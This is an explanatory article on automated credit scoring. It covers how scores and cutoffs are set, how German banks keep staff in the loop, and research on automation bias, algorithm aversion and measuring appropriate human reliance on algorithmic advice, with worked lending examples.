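# Trust, automation bias and algorithm aversion in automated credit scoring

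## How does an automated credit decision work, and where does a person come in?

Automated credit scoring uses a computer program to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay. The program usually produces a credit score, a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. For many small loans, the score determines the decision within minutes and no employee looks at the application. For others, an employee sees the score, or a recommendation based on it, and may accept it or override it, turning a refusal into an approval or the reverse. The employee may follow a wrong score without checking it or dismiss a good one. Either mistake may lose the lender money or deny a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it. Psychologists and economists study when people make these mistakes.

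### From the form to a probability

The applicant enters income, employment, housing and existing debts on a form. The bank adds data it already holds, such as the applicant's account history, and gets a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from many businesses. SCHUFA, a German bureau, computes its new score, which ranges from 100 to 999, by adding up points for twelve criteria. One criterion is payment disruptions, meaning bills or loans that the person did not pay as agreed. According to SCHUFA, a person with none on record gets 264 points for this criterion, and a person who had one and has since resolved it gets 100.

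Lenders usually use statistics on past borrowers to decide how many points each answer on an application earns. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes the method. It is a chapter of the manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, provides for examiners of credit card lenders, and its text dates from 2007. A modeler takes a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants. The modeler then looks for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad ones and assigns points to them.

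A score built this way only ranks people. To turn a score into a probability of default, the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay as agreed, the lender has to check how past borrowers with that score behaved. This step is called calibration, and it can go wrong even when the ranking is sound. In the FDIC's example, a bureau's chart shows one bad account in 20 at a given score, while the bank finds five in 20 among its own customers. The score may still rank the bank's safer applicants above its riskier ones, but the chart understates the risk at that score by a factor of five. A reviewer can therefore have good reason to accept a model's ranking of applicants and still doubt its estimate for any one of them.

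### Where the cutoff comes from

The lender next needs a cutoff, the estimated risk above which it declines an application. Suppose it earns *m* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *L* on a loan that ends in default. If *p* is the probability of default, the expected profit from approving is

(1 − *p*) × *m* − *p* × *L*

and refusing earns nothing. Approving pays when (1 − *p*) × *m* is larger than *p* × *L*, which rearranges to

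*p* < *m* / (*m* + *L*).

With *m* = 10 and *L* = 50 the cutoff is 10/60, or 16.7%. An applicant with a 10% chance of default brings an expected profit of 9 − 5 = 4. One with a 25% chance brings 7.5 − 12.5 = −5, so the lender declines. The cutoff is low because the lender needs five repaid loans to make up for one default.

The formula assigns a cost to two errors. A bad approval, meaning a loan to someone who then defaults, costs the lender *L*. A wrongful rejection, meaning a refusal of someone who would have repaid, costs the lender *m*, but the formula does not include the applicant's loss from being rejected.

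Refusing does not really earn nothing, since the lender can offer the money to somebody else. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) allows for this by assuming that the money goes to an average applicant. If average applicants default 10% of the time, that replacement loan has an expected profit of 4. A wrongful rejection then costs 6 instead of 10, and the cutoff falls to 6/56, or 10.7%. (Crediting the replacement loan to every refusal, including the justified ones, would bring it to exactly 10%.)

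The inputs are also less certain than the algebra. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) gives one reference point: the interest on a loan, after the lender's own cost of funds, should at least cover the expected loss, which is 5 for *L* = 50 and an average default rate of 10%. The same paper cites the statistician David Hand's warning that such costs are in general extremely difficult to determine. In practice, according to the FDIC, managers compare the revenue from a higher approval rate with the cost of the extra bad accounts, and often consider marketing and customer service expenses too. A bank that wants to grow can loosen the cutoff and accept more losses. So a loan officer who thinks a refusal is wrong may disagree with the managers' choice of cutoff rather than with the model.

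### Who decides

Once a lender has an estimate and a cutoff, it can leave the decision to the software, have the software recommend and a person decide, or send only the unclear and contested cases to a person.

Full automation is common where loans are small and standard. *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), by Germany's financial supervisor BaFin, found that some banks grant instalment loans this way, mostly without any employee involved unless the client is new. In the United States, Upstart, which connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions, describes over 90% of its loans as fully automated, meaning that Upstart itself does not intervene. The share was 91% in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*.

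Lenders keep a person in the process for larger or more complicated loans. BaFin found no fully automated decisions in building finance, where employees verify the data and the value of the property even when the bank replies within minutes. Corporate loans above a certain size require a second vote, and staff must document their own assessment of the risk. Lenders employ reviewers partly because of such rules and European data protection law, which restricts decisions based on automated processing alone.

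Some lenders take a middle course and refer doubtful cases to a person. The FDIC notes that some card issuers set a band of scores around the cutoff and send anyone inside it to a person for further review. Others use two scores and look harder at applicants who pass on one and fail on the other. In American mortgage lending, Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, runs a program that returns recommendations such as "Approve" or "Refer with Caution". Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) explains that "Refer with Caution" signals a greater risk of serious delinquency. If serious errors in the credit report produced that result, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lets the lender consider assessing the loan by hand, if the loan type allows it.

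### The traffic light in German banks

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole process for German consumer loans of up to about one million euros. Most of the team work at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. They interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others came from organisations such as SCHUFA, BaFin and debt counselling services.

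In the process they describe, the bank's system combines the bureau's score with an internal rating based mainly on income, spending and account history, then displays a colour. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has reached no clear result, so the file goes to a risk analyst, who can consider further criteria and decides largely independently of the system.

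An expert in credit risk management told the researchers that "people make the decisions", and that an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. That seems a fair description of the analyst's job, but not of the front desk's. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a companion report for practitioners, concludes that front-desk staff have in effect no discretion when the system shows green or red. On yellow, they can usually do no more than give the analyst a non-binding recommendation. They can look up the score behind the colour, but the system does not display it by default, and interviewees said that looking it up is unusual. Approval records therefore cannot show whether an employee who approves every green application trusts the system.

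The basis for the colour is a little uncertain. The experts whom Züger and colleagues interviewed described simple rules set by management, with no machine learning. BaFin reported that automated lending decisions typically use logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of characteristics and that BaFin counts as machine learning. The two accounts may describe different layers of one process, since a bank can apply fixed rules to a score that somebody else computed statistically. They may also reflect different banks, as the HIIG team warn that they have seen only a small part of the industry. Some bank staff who worked with the system every day called it AI, while managers explained that it was not. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) warns that this confusion may lead staff to accept recommendations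 uncritically or question them too much. The interviews make that plausible, but they did not measure how often either happens.

### What the person may know that the system does not

The usual argument for keeping a person involved is that people can take in facts that a form leaves out. Economists distinguish between hard and soft information. Hard information, as Liberti and Petersen (2018) define it in *Information*, is almost always a number, such as a salary or a count of late payments. It means the same to everyone who reads it, so one person can collect it and another person, or a program, can use it. Soft information depends on its context and on who gathered it. The standard example is a loan officer's impression, after years of dealings, that a borrower is honest. Scoring the impression does not make it hard, because one officer's 3 for honesty may not mean the same as another's.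 Soft information therefore tends to stay with the officer who collected it, who often makes the decision too. Liberti and Petersen treat the distinction as a continuum, and much of what banks know falls somewhere in the middle.

The German interviews include cases that people often describe as "human judgment" but that have little to do with soft information. A business customer adviser told Züger and colleagues about a couple in which the man had accepted severance pay shortly before retirement. His pension would start in exactly ten months and the payment easily covered the gap, but the rating system treated him as having no income. The pension date and the severance payment were both hard information, but the form had no place for them. A better form might have removed the need for an exception. Another banker recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave, which went through because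 a colleague agreed to process everything by hand.

But in the same interviews, the adviser also described colleagues in the credit department who turn down a sound customer because the bank once had a default in that customer's line of business. A financial researcher knew of a lender that will refuse even a consumer loan with everything in order on paper if the employee has a bad gut feeling. Interviewees did not report whether the exceptional loans were repaid, and they could not know whether the refused customers would have paid.

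Some evidence suggests that soft information can do harm. Campbell (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, used internal records of a large federal credit union, a member-owned lender in the United States. Decisions that drew on soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy, before weekends and around national holidays. At these times, officers had little attention to spare for interpreting the information.

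### Following a score, overruling it, and being wrong

Three terms describe ways people respond to automated recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's judgment in favour of a human one that is no better. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight when it appears to come from an algorithm. Whether this is sensible depends on how good the algorithm is.

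Suppose the system estimates that an applicant has a 25% chance of default, above the cutoff of 16.7%, and shows the officer a red light. The estimate rests on an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, and a letter in the file proves this. An officer who refuses the application because of the red light, without opening the letter, shows automation bias. Now suppose the debt is real and the model has a better record than the bank's officers on applicants of this kind. An officer who approves the application anyway, because a colleague liked the applicant and the officer believes a computer cannot judge character, shows algorithm aversion.

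In *Trust, automation bias and aversion*, a review that applies research from aviation and other fields to credit, Gsenger and Strle (2021) distinguish two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, as the officer with the unopened letter did. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem, such as a forged payslip, because the system raised no alarm. They also cite a study by Schäufele in which people who worked with credit scores saw no reason to question them, although they could have filed an objection. Gsenger and Strle interpret this as a sign of automation bias. It may be, but people could also leave scores unquestioned because they have learned that the scores are usually right, and the finding as Gsenger and Strle report it does not distinguish between these explanations.

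Neither agreeing with a score nor overriding it is in itself an error. The FDIC wants lenders whose scoring works to override it with considerable caution, and regards a high volume of overrides as equivalent to having no cutoff. Züger and colleagues, by contrast, count the freedom to make exceptions among the strengths of German practice. Whether an override helps depends on the information it adds to the score.

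The outcome of a single loan doesn't show who was right, either. Suppose the estimates are accurate and a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 25% chance of default. About 75 of them would have repaid, so the lender has made about 75 wrongful rejections. But it has given up 750 in profit to avoid 1,250 in losses, which is the purpose of the cutoff. The lender never sees whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and lending to them to find out would cost too much. Modelers have to guess how they would have behaved, a procedure known as reject inference. An officer who overrides one of these refusals on a whim has a 75% chance of seeing the borrower repay, so any test of whether people rely on a score too much or too little needs a better measure than the outcome of one loan.

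## How can one tell whether a lender trusts a score too much or too little?

Researchers can measure trust by asking loan officers how they feel about a score, and reliance by observing what they do with it. Trust is an attitude, the belief or feeling that one can depend on a system, while reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's output change or settle a decision. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general and reject one recommendation. At the front desks of German banks, staff rely almost completely on a green or red light, whatever they think of the system.

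Neither measure shows by itself whether an officer relies on the algorithm too much or too little. Over-reliance means following the algorithm when one should not, and under-reliance means failing to follow it when one should, so any test needs a standard for when an officer should follow it. Researchers have proposed several, and the same officer can look over-reliant by one standard and under-reliant by another.

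### What a trust questionnaire measures

Most researchers who study trust use a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI this way. In by far the most popular questionnaire, published by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury in 2000, people rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive".

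Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) had already described how they built their trust scale in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report to the US Air Force. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 words by whether they related to trust, and wrote descriptions of trust that supplied more words. Then 120 people at the university rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or to distrust. Words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust (a correlation of about −0.95), so the team concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. Finally, participants judged how similar pairs of words were, and the team wrote the scale's twelve statements from the resulting clusters.

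That correlation only describes vocabulary. An officer who trusts a credit model may still distrust it in some respects, even if nearly everyone agrees that "loyalty" and "betray" have opposing meanings. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work and fill in the questionnaire. The answers fitted acceptably only when the team treated the seven positive and five negative statements as separate measures, rather than as a single scale from distrust to trust.

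Whether the positive and negative statements are scored together or separately affects the results. Suppose one officer has no opinion and answers 4 to all twelve statements. Another answers 6 to all twelve, because the model is excellent on salaried applicants and erratic on the self-employed. If a researcher reverses the negative statements, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and averages all twelve, the officers score 4.0 and 4.3. Separate scores would make the second officer's mixed feelings obvious.

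The questionnaire raises other doubts. In *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires about robots, expert reviewers point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words and may never have tested the statements they made from them. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original version skews toward positive ratings, so a fairly high average is weak evidence that staff trust a system.

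Even a flawless questionnaire would not show whether the system deserves the trust, and it can miss a change in behaviour. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. For about half of them, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. When their first judgment was wrong and the AI's advice was right, these participants corrected themselves 39% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group. But the two groups' average trust ratings, on a shorter questionnaire, were nearly the same, at 4.4 and 4.45 out of 7. The difference in behaviour only just reached statistical significance, so it may not be real, but if it is, the trust ratings did not reflect it.

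In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and came to a similar view: ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, so researchers have to look at people's decisions.

### How far an estimate moves

In most of these experiments, a participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used it.

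If the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%. The algorithm's estimate is 4%, and the officer settles on 7%. The weight of advice is (7 − 10) / (4 − 10) = 0.5. An officer who ignores the algorithm scores 0, one who adopts its estimate scores 1, and one who moves away from it gets a negative number. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that this is the only one of the common measures that extends to numerical estimates. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in an appendix, which would turn 0.5 into 2.)

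The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. An officer who starts at 5%, is advised 4% and ends at 3% gets a weight of 2. If the officer starts at 4%, the formula divides by zero. The same weight may also change the lending decision in one case and not in another. Suppose the cutoff is 16.7%. An officer who starts at 10%, is advised 4% and ends at 7% has a weight of 0.5, but would have approved the loan anyway. One who starts at 20%, is advised 12% and ends at 16% also has a weight of 0.5, but has switched from refusing the loan to approving it.

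Whether 0.5 is too much or too little depends on how accurate the officer and the algorithm are. Suppose the officer's estimates typically miss the true risk by 4 percentage points and the algorithm's by 2, that neither is consistently too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The combined error is smallest when each estimate is weighted in inverse proportion to its squared error. The algorithm's weight is then 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8, so an officer who moves only halfway towards the algorithm's estimate relies on it too little.

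However, an officer and an algorithm that work from the same application form tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the algorithm in this example rises to 1, because the officer's estimate no longer adds anything. Weighting the two equally is right only if the officer is about as accurate as the algorithm. Nobody observes an applicant's true risk, so a researcher has to estimate these errors from groups of borrowers.

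### One hundred applications

Loan officers usually have to approve or refuse an application, so lenders also need a measure for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose we know whether each of 100 applicants would repay a loan. A decision is right if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. For each application, the officer first decides alone, then sees the algorithm's recommendation and decides again.

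| Officer's first decision | Algorithm | Applications | What the officer then does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 60 | keeps the decision | 60 |
| wrong | right | 20 | switches in 8, holds firm in 12 | 8 |
| right | wrong | 10 | switches in 3, holds firm in 7 | 7 |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | keeps the decision | 0 |

Alone, the officer is right 70 times and the algorithm 80 times. With the algorithm's help, the officer is right 75 times.

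Schemmer and colleagues describe such a result with two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often an officer whose first judgment was wrong switches to correct advice, here in 8 of 20 cases, or 0.4. Relative self-reliance is how often an officer whose first judgment was right keeps it despite wrong advice, here in 7 of 10 cases, or 0.7. An officer who always followed the algorithm would score 1 and 0 and be right 80 times, while one who always ignored it would score 0 and 1 and be right 70 times. An officer who always knew when to follow the algorithm and when to keep their own judgment would score 1 on both ratios and be right 90 times, the maximum possible because both are wrong about the last ten applicants.

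The ratios leave out the 70 applications on which the officer and the algorithm agreed from the start. If an officer already wanted to approve a loan and the algorithm recommended approval, the advice may not have influenced the officer's decision to approve it.

Simpler measures do not make this distinction. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the system's. Here it is 81%, because the officer agreed with the algorithm at the outset in 70 cases and switched to its decision in 11 more. A manager who saw only that figure might suspect the officer of rubber-stamping. The switch fraction, which covers only the cases of initial disagreement, is 11 out of 30, or 37%. The algorithm was right in two thirds of those 30 cases, but the officer overruled it in nearly two thirds, which indicates under-reliance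 despite the high rate of agreement.

Another common method counts a case as over-reliance when the final decision matches a wrong recommendation, and as under-reliance when it departs from a right one. By this count, the officer accepts 13 of the algorithm's 20 wrong recommendations, including the ten on which both were wrong from the start, and rejects only 12 of its 80 right ones. The officer now seems to over-rely on the algorithm, yet would have been right more often by following it every time.

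Researchers have not agreed on which count to use. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten judged recommendations by their results in this way, and ten followed Schemmer and colleagues. Only two of the 22 used loan data, and 20 recruited lay people, so this literature's typical figures may not apply to loan officers.

### What a rational officer would have done

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction in published experiments. People helped by an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. But researchers attributed most of the loss to over-reliance, meaning that people accepted wrong advice.

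Guo and colleagues propose comparing the person with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information. For each file, this decision-maker judges whether the person or the algorithm is more likely to be right and follows that one. They still make mistakes, because nobody can see the future, but those mistakes are not over-reliance.

Suppose that nothing in the 30 disputed files shows who is right. The algorithm is right in two-thirds of them, so a rational officer follows it in all 30 and makes 80 right decisions in total. This officer's relative self-reliance is 0, the worst possible score, although no one with the same information could have done better. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an AI's errors follow no pattern, people should follow either their own judgment or the AI, whichever does better on average. They designed their ratios for cases where people can recognise at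 least some of the AI's errors.

Now suppose that ten of the disputed files contain a letter that the algorithm never read, and that the officer is right about eight of these. The algorithm is right about 18 of the other 20. A rational officer keeps the first decision on the ten files with a letter and follows the algorithm on the 20 without one. This gives the benchmark of 60 + 8 + 18 = 86 right decisions. The best result without looking at individual files is 80, from always following the algorithm, which Guo and colleagues call the baseline. The officer's judgment can therefore add at most 6 right decisions to what the algorithm achieves alone.

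The real officer reached 75, so 11 right decisions went missing. To find out why, Guo and colleagues would ask how a rational officer would do with the same number of switches, 11. This officer would use all of them on files without a letter and on average be right 78.8 times. The difference between 86 and 78.8 is due to switching too seldom, and the difference between 78.8 and 75 to switching in the wrong files. Write *R* for the benchmark, *R*₀ for the baseline, *R*ᵐ for the rational result with the officer's own number of switches and *B* for what the officer achieved:

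reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀) = (86 − 78.8) / 6 = 1.2

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀) = (78.8 − 75) / 6 ≈ 0.63

The two add up to more than 1 because the officer did worse than the baseline. On these figures, the lender's main problem is that the officer follows the algorithm too rarely. Showing the officer the algorithm's track record might help.

But accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, while a lender loses more by approving a loan that defaults than by refusing one that would have been repaid. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs, which can change the diagnosis. Suppose that in all 30 disputes the officer wanted to refuse and the algorithm recommended approval, with the same profit of 10 on a repaid loan and loss of 50 on a default as before. Refusing all 30 earns nothing. Approving all 30 earns 20 × 10 − 10 × 50 = −300, although more of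 the decisions are right. The officer approved 11, of which 8 repaid and 3 defaulted, and earned 8 × 10 − 3 × 50 = −70. A rational officer would have approved the 20 applicants without a letter and earned 18 × 10 − 2 × 50 = 80.

If the rational officer had approved only 11 of those 20, the average profit would have been 44. Switching too seldom therefore accounts for only 36 of the 150 shortfall, and switching in the wrong files accounts for the other 114. If the lender simply told this officer to follow the algorithm more, it could end up close to the −300.

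The same thing can happen with real data. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's advice. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did accept its answers too often, but this hurt their performance far less than choosing poorly which answers to accept.

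The rational standard also casts doubt on how Schemmer and colleagues read their own results. They call a relative AI reliance of 30% severe under-reliance. To study both kinds of error, they had picked reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Participants without highlighted words were right about 55.5% of the time on their own, so when they disagreed with the AI, they were right slightly more often than it was. Someone who could not tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore it, and even 30% might have been too much. Participants could not have known this, because the team did not tell them how accurate the AI was.

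The benchmark is hard to calculate for real loan files because no two are quite alike, and a computer that treats every file as unique can "predict" every outcome perfectly in hindsight. In the example, that would put the benchmark at 90. Guo and colleagues use such a figure as an upper bound and find a lower bound by sorting similar files into groups, much as the letter divided the 30 disputes into two. Reporting only the upper bound makes officers look worse than they are.

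### What a lender's own records leave out

A bank has thousands of past decisions on file, but its records usually lack two things needed to calculate these measures.

A typical record contains the score, the recommendation and the final decision, but not the officer's first judgment. In the example, the records would show 81 decisions that match the algorithm and 19 that do not. The 11 loans that the officer approved after changing their mind would look the same as those the officer wanted to approve from the start. The lender can therefore calculate the agreement fraction and the override rate, but not the weight of advice, the switch fraction or either of the two ratios.

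Lenders also cannot observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the "label", here whether the person repaid, exists only for people whom an earlier decision selected. An officer's judgment therefore helps determine which data are available to test it.

Recording first judgments would not solve this, because the lender still could not see whether refused applicants would have repaid. In all 30 disputes, the officer initially wanted to refuse. The lender would know that 11 applicants got a loan after the officer switched, and that 8 of them repaid and 3 defaulted. It would not know that 12 of the 19 refused applicants would have repaid and 7 would have defaulted. Relative AI reliance is 8 / (8 + 12) and relative self-reliance is 7 / (7 + 3), so the lender would be missing the 12 for the first and the 7 for the second.

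The lender cannot reliably fill the gap by assuming that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved ones. Since 8 of the 11 approved applicants repaid, that assumption predicts that about 14 of the 19 refused ones would have done so, but the true figure is 12. The estimate is too high because the officer had some ability to spot bad risks and refused more of them. If the officer had been biased against good applicants, the estimate would have been too low. The lender cannot tell from the records alone how large the error is or in which direction it runs.

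Overrides in the other direction are easier to assess. Suppose an officer approves 100 applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, and 10 default. If each repaid loan earns 10 and each default loses 50, the loans earn 90 × 10 − 10 × 50 = 400, so the overrides were profitable on average. But the lender still cannot tell from its accounts how many good applicants the officer refused because the algorithm recommended it, which is a form of automation bias.

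### Designs that fill the gaps

The cheapest solution is a laboratory experiment with old loan files. The researcher chooses loans whose outcome is already known, asks participants for a decision, shows them the score and asks again. This supplies the two missing pieces, the decision made without the score and the loan's outcome, so the researcher can calculate every measure described above. However, a lender approved every one of these loans, so the files exclude the most doubtful applicants. Participants also lose far less from a mistake than a bank loses from a bad loan.

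Asking people for a first judgment may change how they behave. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction relied on it at a rate closer to the best one than those who saw it from the start, though they were slightly worse at telling when it was right. A study that makes loan officers commit to a judgment first may therefore understate how badly they rely on a score in ordinary work, where they see it from the start.

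First judgments may also not stay independent. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients before and after seeing an AI's advice. During the study, the researchers realised that repeated contact with the AI could influence even the estimates people gave before seeing its advice on a patient, so they added a check for this to their analysis. An officer who has seen thousands of scores may likewise have learned to judge applicants much as the model scores them. Some of the initial agreement between officer and model, which the two ratios ignore, would then come from reliance on the model in earlier cases.

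A working bank can have its software withhold the score until the officer has entered a provisional decision, or hide the score for a random half of the applications. The second method doesn't require a provisional decision, because the difference in approval rates between the halves shows the score's average effect on decisions. That difference does not show which decisions the score changed, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

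A lender can learn about the applicants it refuses by approving a few of them at random, which is fairly cheap close to the cutoff. If a repaid loan earns 10 and a default loses 50, a loan with a 20% chance of default loses 2 on average, so 100 such loans would lose about 200, the profit on 20 repaid loans. A lender can also randomly assign each application to an officer or an algorithm, as in one experiment with auto loans, and compare the profits. This shows which of them earns more, but not whether officers rely on the algorithm too much or too little, because they never see its output.

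Some lenders may be able to compare officers instead. Suppose a lender assigns applications to officers at random. A strict officer approves 60 out of 100, and 6 of those borrowers default. A lenient officer approves 80 out of 100, and 10 default. The lender knows how all 80 of the lenient officer's loans turned out, so it can work out what would have happened if the algorithm had refused the 20 it considered riskiest. If 6 of those 20 defaulted, 4 defaults remain among the other 60. The strict officer also approved 60 loans but had 6 defaults, which suggests that the strict officer should give the algorithm more say over whom to refuse.

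This comparison works only if both officers see similar applicants, so it fails if the lenient one handles the bank's long-standing customers. It also cannot cover the 20 applicants whom even the lenient officer turned down. Some of them probably borrowed elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have their repayment records, but those loans were on another lender's terms and went only to applicants that lender accepted.

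## Why do people over-follow some algorithms and ignore others?

Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation, which had added computers to cockpits to reduce human error. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick suspected that these computers also led to errors people would not otherwise have made. Participants in their experiments worked with joysticks and gauges, but like loan officers, they could either check the system's output or act on it without checking.

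### Accurate gauges and a faulty aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple computer simulation. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and pressed others when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that alerted them to these events and displayed an instruction. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right.

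Each student dealt with 100 events. The aid gave no alert for six of them, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also displayed six instructions that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and 23% followed all six.

Students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. A credit score could similarly improve a loan officer's decisions on average while making them worse on the few files where the score is wrong.

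The students followed the aid too often even though they underrated its accuracy. It gave the right instruction 94% of the time, but they estimated about 82%. However, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). The correlation was slightly stronger (0.66) for students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges.

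If responsibility matters, a second person might reduce errors or might make each person less careful. Skitka tested this with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, and pairs made about as many errors as individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did training students that they must verify. Explaining in advance that people can follow an aid's wrong instructions and miss events it does not announce reduced only the first kind of error. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Banks that require a second vote on large corporate loans may therefore gain less from it than they expect, at least if both voters start from the same score.

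### Where attention goes

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that these errors result from how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks has to choose what to check, and a system that is nearly always right gives them little reason to check the information behind it. The evidence that Gsenger and Strle review fits this account. People overlook more failures when a system is highly reliable and when they are busy, and they catch more when the system fails occasionally.

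Parasuraman and Manzey identified three causes of automation bias. People prefer simple rules to thorough analysis, they believe computers analyse better than they do, and they make less effort when they share a task, even with a machine. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that systems that recommend an action cause more automation bias than systems that only help people analyse information.

Inattention cannot explain every case of over-following. Skitka points out that a person who follows a computer's wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the computer. Similarly, a loan officer may leave a letter in the file unopened, or may read it and still side with the score. Asking officers to open every letter would help only with the first problem.

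People may also follow an algorithm because others do. Gsenger and Strle describe an experiment by Alexander and colleagues in which participants earned $5 for each maze they solved within a minute, and could pay $2 for an algorithm's help. The researchers told one group nothing about the algorithm, another that it was 75% accurate, a third that 54% of people used it, and a fourth that 70% did. Information about other people's choices persuaded participants more than the accuracy figure did. In a branch where everyone follows the score, a new employee may do the same without learning how accurate it is.

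### After the first mistake

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, takes its name from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of a statistical algorithm or to those of a person. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, although it forecast better than the person. This was true even of participants who had seen it do better. When both made the same mistake, people lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly.

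Gsenger and Strle suggest that people expect a machine to be perfect, but trust a human adviser to notice and correct mistakes. The second expectation has some basis, since a fixed formula will repeat its error until somebody changes it. But it is a poor reason to choose a forecaster with a worse record when money is at stake.

Lending gives staff many chances to lose trust in an algorithm, because some approved borrowers default even when the model estimates risk perfectly. Suppose a lender approves 100 applicants who each have a 10% chance of default. About ten will default, as the model predicts. A loan officer who regards each default as the model's mistake may start to prefer a colleague's instinct. Staff don't see which rejected applicants would have repaid, so nearly all the failures they see are approved loans that defaulted.

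Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) seemed to find the opposite. As Gsenger and Strle report, people in their experiments preferred an algorithm's recommendations when estimating numbers or forecasting which songs would be popular and who would be attracted to whom. Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation. Experts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

One difference between the two sets of experiments is whether people had already seen the algorithm make mistakes. Gsenger and Strle conclude that people tend to prefer an algorithm's advice until they learn of its mistakes, which fits both sets. A lender's staff might therefore follow a new score readily in the first months and turn against it once the first loans default.

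The experiments also asked people to do different things. Suppose an officer puts an applicant's risk at 10% and receives advice that it is 20%. The officer moves to 15% if the advice comes from an algorithm and to 13% if it comes from a colleague. The weight of advice is 0.5 for the algorithm and 0.3 for the colleague, so the officer shows algorithm appreciation. But the officer still gives the original estimate half the weight, and might refuse to let the algorithm decide alone. If the algorithm deserves a weight of 0.8, the officer relies on it too little.

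Not everyone treats answers from humans and algorithms differently. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked 349 people in the United Kingdom to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and paid them 50 pence for each correct judgment. One group learned that economists had written the answers, another learned that AI chatbots had, and a third learned nothing about the source. All three groups saw the same answers. Participants accepted about as many answers from chatbots as from economists, whether the question had a clear mathematical answer or required more judgment.

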